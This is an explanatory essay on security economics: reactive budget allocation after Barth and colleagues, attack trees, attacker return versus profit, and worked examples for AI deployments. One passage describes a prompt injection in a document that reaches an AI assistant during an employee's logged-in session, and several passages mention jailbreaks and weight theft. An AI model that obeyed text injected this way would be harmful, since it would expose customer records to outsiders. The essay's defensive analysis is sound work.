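*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines how to divide a fixed budget among the steps of possible attacks. Spending on a step raises the attacker's cost in proportion, but a step with more openings to defend needs more money for the same increase. The attacker collects a reward at each point reached, and the defender tries to minimize the highest available return on attack.

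If only one thing is worth stealing, the best defence is a perimeter, which is the set of steps that blocks every route to the target and is cheapest to defend. The defender spends the whole budget on those steps and makes each one equally expensive for the attacker.

Defence in depth becomes the best choice when the attacker can also gain something on the way in. For example, a web server might stand in front of a database. The dollar amounts here are invented, but they give the same returns as the case Barth and colleagues describe. The server is worth $10,000 to a thief, and the database is worth another $90,000. Each dollar spent on the server adds $1 to the thief's cost, while each dollar spent on the database adds $9 because the database has a simpler interface to defend. The defender has $20,000 to spend.

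| How the defender spends $20,000 | Return from the server alone | Return from both |
|---|---|---|
| All on the server | 0.5 | 5 |
| All on the database | Unlimited | 0.56 |
| Half on each | 1 | 1 |

Protecting only the database leaves the server unprotected, while protecting only the server spends the budget where it buys the least security. If the budget is split equally, the thief can at best break even. In this model, the second layer is worth funding because it protects something the first can't protect cheaply. The model doesn't justify adding layers in general.

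The best split also depends on whether attackers care about return or profit. In another of their cases, two targets are worth 1 and 10, and the defender has 9 to spend. Spending it all on the larger target limits the attacker's profit to 1 on either target, but the smaller one then costs nothing to attack, so its return is unlimited. An attacker short of money or staff might care most about return, while a well-funded one would probably prefer the larger profit.

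Barth and colleagues assume that attacker cost rises steadily with spending. This assumption suits a manager dividing staff time among teams better than one choosing among three products, because a defense such as a sandbox is either in place or not.

### Planning ahead or reacting to attacks

Planning requires the defender to know the possible attacks and what each is worth to the attacker. Barth and colleagues propose a method that requires neither, and the defender can start without knowing the system's weak points. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the steps the attacker used, favouring those that are easier to defend. The rest stays where it is because the allocation also takes earlier attacks into account.

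They prove that this defender eventually does almost as well as one who knew every weakness in advance and chose the best fixed plan. The attacker's extra average profit per attack is at most

extra profit = B√(ln E ÷ 2T) + B(ln E + a) ÷ T

*B* is the budget, *E* is the number of steps, *T* is the number of attacks so far, and *a* is the average increase in attacker cost per dollar spent on a step. If there are 30 steps and *a* is 1, the limit is about 17 percent of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.3 percent after 10,000.

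The reacting defender can do better than a planner with wrong information. If one of ten stores holds everything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one has to protect all ten equally. The reacting defender learns which one matters by seeing which one attackers target.

The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can move money without penalty, and the defender can see how each attack worked. Jailbreak attempts on a hosted model often meet these conditions because they are frequent, most do limited damage, and engineers can move from one filter to another. But a provider can't react to a jailbreak it never notices. Theft of weights fails the first condition because one success may be irreversible, and secure buildings and special chips fail the second because they take years to prepare.

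*How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (Johnson, 2013) describes research on 2,386 US hospitals over five years, which found that investing in security in advance was more cost-effective than investing after breaches and was associated with fewer failures. This may be only because better-run hospitals both plan more and suffer fewer breaches. The hospitals also weren't following the method that Barth and colleagues analysed, in which defenders learn from every attack rather than waiting for a serious one.

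### When one cost is unknown

A company may not be able to estimate reliably what the cheapest attack through a deployed model would cost. In another hypothetical case, a thief can reach a company's customer records through its software for $110,000 or through its AI assistant for between $200 and $15,000. The company is considering three defences. It could harden the software until an attack through it costs $300,000. It could buy a filter meant to make the assistant ten times as expensive to manipulate. Or it could let the assistant open records only during a logged-in employee's session, so that the thief would also have to steal a session, at a cost of $40,000.

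| Defence | Cheapest path if manipulating the assistant costs $200 | If it costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $15,000 |
| Harden the software | $200 | $15,000 |
| Tenfold filter | $2,000 | $110,000 |
| Require a stolen session | $40,200 | $55,000 |

Hardening the software doesn't raise the attacker's cost, because the assistant is cheaper to attack at either end of the range. Requiring a session adds $40,000 to that cost, however much it takes to manipulate the assistant, so the company can choose this option without a more precise estimate.

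The filter would raise the cost of the theft more than the session requirement would if manipulating the assistant costs more than about $4,400. But the company doesn't know whether it costs that much, and a newly published jailbreak could reduce the cost to almost nothing. The theft would then cost almost nothing with the filter, but still $40,000 with the session requirement. A company that wants the best result in the worst case should require a session.

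A red team that manipulates the assistant for $300 would show that the filter is the weaker choice. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, as with any red team. Testing is worth paying for when the result could change what the company buys.

The $40,000 figure is reliable only if the thief has to steal a session. A prompt injection in a document could reach the assistant while an employee is logged in, letting the thief use that employee's session without paying to steal one. To keep the two steps separate, the company would have to prevent outside text from triggering access to records, for example by requiring approval outside the model. It could also limit each session to a few customers' records, which would reduce the thief's gain as well.

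Whether $40,000 is enough depends on how much the attacker would gain. If the records would sell for $30,000, the return on attack falls from 2–150 to 0.55–0.75, so the theft loses money even at the high end. If they would sell for $100,000, the return is still 1.8–2.5, so the theft remains profitable and the company would have to add another step or make less data available.

This approach is harder to use against jailbreaks that produce harmful text, because the attacker wants the text itself and doesn't need to go on to reach a payment system or database. The provider can still make attackers get past an earlier step with a better-known cost. For example, if only verified organisations can use a dangerous ability, an outsider needs a verified account as well as a jailbreak.

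### Attackers who don't want money

A state that wants a rival's model, an activist who wants to embarrass a company and a teenager who wants to impress friends may all attack at a financial loss. Their gain has no market price, so the developer can't tell when an attack costs more than it is worth to them. Comparing the attack's cost with the attacker's budget is more useful.

By that comparison, the three purchases for the weight-theft tree achieve little. They raise the cost of the cheapest theft from $60,000 to $165,000. Both figures are above the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a lone professional and well below the $1 million it assigns to a crime syndicate. The higher cost might still lead a syndicate interested in profit to choose another target, but one working for a client who badly wants the weights could afford the theft with or without the purchases.

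Deterrence also becomes less dependable as the number of possible attackers grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 500 capable groups independently has a 0.2 percent chance of attacking despite the cost. The chance that at least one attacks is then about 63 percent. A cost that deters nearly every group can therefore still fail to protect something that only one group has to steal.

Against attackers who are willing to lose money, the developer needs defences such as detection fast enough to stop the theft, or compartments that limit what an attacker can take in one successful attack.

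### Losses that fall on other people

An attack can cause losses much larger than the attacker's gain. If a fraudster earns $5,000 by misusing a model and the victims lose $500,000, an attack cost of $6,000 is enough to deter the fraudster, but someone who wants to cause the harm for its own sake may still pay it. If the victims aren't the developer's customers, their losses may never appear in the developer's budget.

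Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added outsiders' losses to the 2002 model and found that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the outsiders' expected loss. If a firm expects to lose $1 million and outsiders $9 million, the firm's own losses justify spending at most about $370,000, and the outsiders' losses could add as much as $3.3 million. The doubts about the original 37 percent apply to this result too, but a firm that considers only its own losses clearly could spend far too little.

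Firms can also fail to coordinate. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulated about 5,000 firms and 50 ransomware groups, which demand money to restore a victim's data. Requiring each firm to spend at least 2 percent of its resources on security each round produced better overall results than letting each firm choose what was best for itself, while mandatory insurance made almost no difference.

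The 2 percent figure is less certain than the finding about coordination. Hastings and Sethumadhavan estimated that average firms spend 1 percent of their resources on security and stop 28 percent of attacks, then chose a curve through that point. The curve implies that an initial investment of 2 percent would stop about 52 percent of attacks, but nobody measured that result. They also studied ransomware, so setting a minimum investment for AI developers would require separate evidence.

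### Catastrophic losses

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a firm cares only about average results. A firm that could lose everything may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that outcome. Barth and colleagues exclude such losses too, because a defender can't learn from an attack it doesn't survive.

Estimates of expected loss are also least reliable here. Suppose the theft of a model would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected yearly loss is $1 million if the yearly chance of theft is 0.01 percent, and $10 million if it is 0.1 percent. No developer has enough experience of such thefts to know which chance is closer to the truth, so the calculation could be used to justify almost any budget in that range.

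The developer can instead decide which attackers the system must withstand, as in RAND's security levels, and pay for the protection that requires. Attacker cost still helps the developer find weak paths within that system. It shouldn't determine when to stop spending, because making theft unprofitable for ordinary criminals doesn't deter the most dangerous attackers. If the developer can't afford the required protection, it can reduce what a thief could take, or delay building or deploying the model.

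### Expected loss and compliance lists

Many organisations budget by expected loss, multiplying the chance of each kind of incident by its cost and then buying the defences that reduce the total most. This method includes accidents and outages, which an attack tree omits, and lets a manager compare security with other uses of the money. But it can mislead when attackers choose their route. Suppose statistics from other firms give a yearly chance of 8 percent for theft through software, 3 percent through logins and 1 percent through insiders, and each theft would cost the company $2 million. The expected yearly losses are $160,000, $60,000 and $20,000, which suggests buying the sandbox first. But a thief who can use any of the three paths would still steal a login, at a cost to the thief of $60,000.

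The statistics still have some use, because some attackers know only one method, and a sandbox would stop those who rely on software flaws. A defender does better to set a system's share of the budget by expected loss and to use attacker cost to choose where to strengthen that system against someone who can switch paths.

A compliance list requires certain defences regardless of where the organisation is weak. If a list required the sandbox and two-person approval but not the login keys, the developer would spend $110,000 and the cheapest theft would still cost an attacker $60,000. A list written before the company deployed its AI assistant might not cover the assistant.

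But a developer can follow a list of required controls without guessing about attackers, and an auditor can check whether the developer has done so. Such a list can also make firms protect outsiders whose losses they would otherwise ignore. A developer can meet the required minimum first, then use an attack tree to decide how to spend the rest of the budget, starting with any cheap attack path that the list left open.
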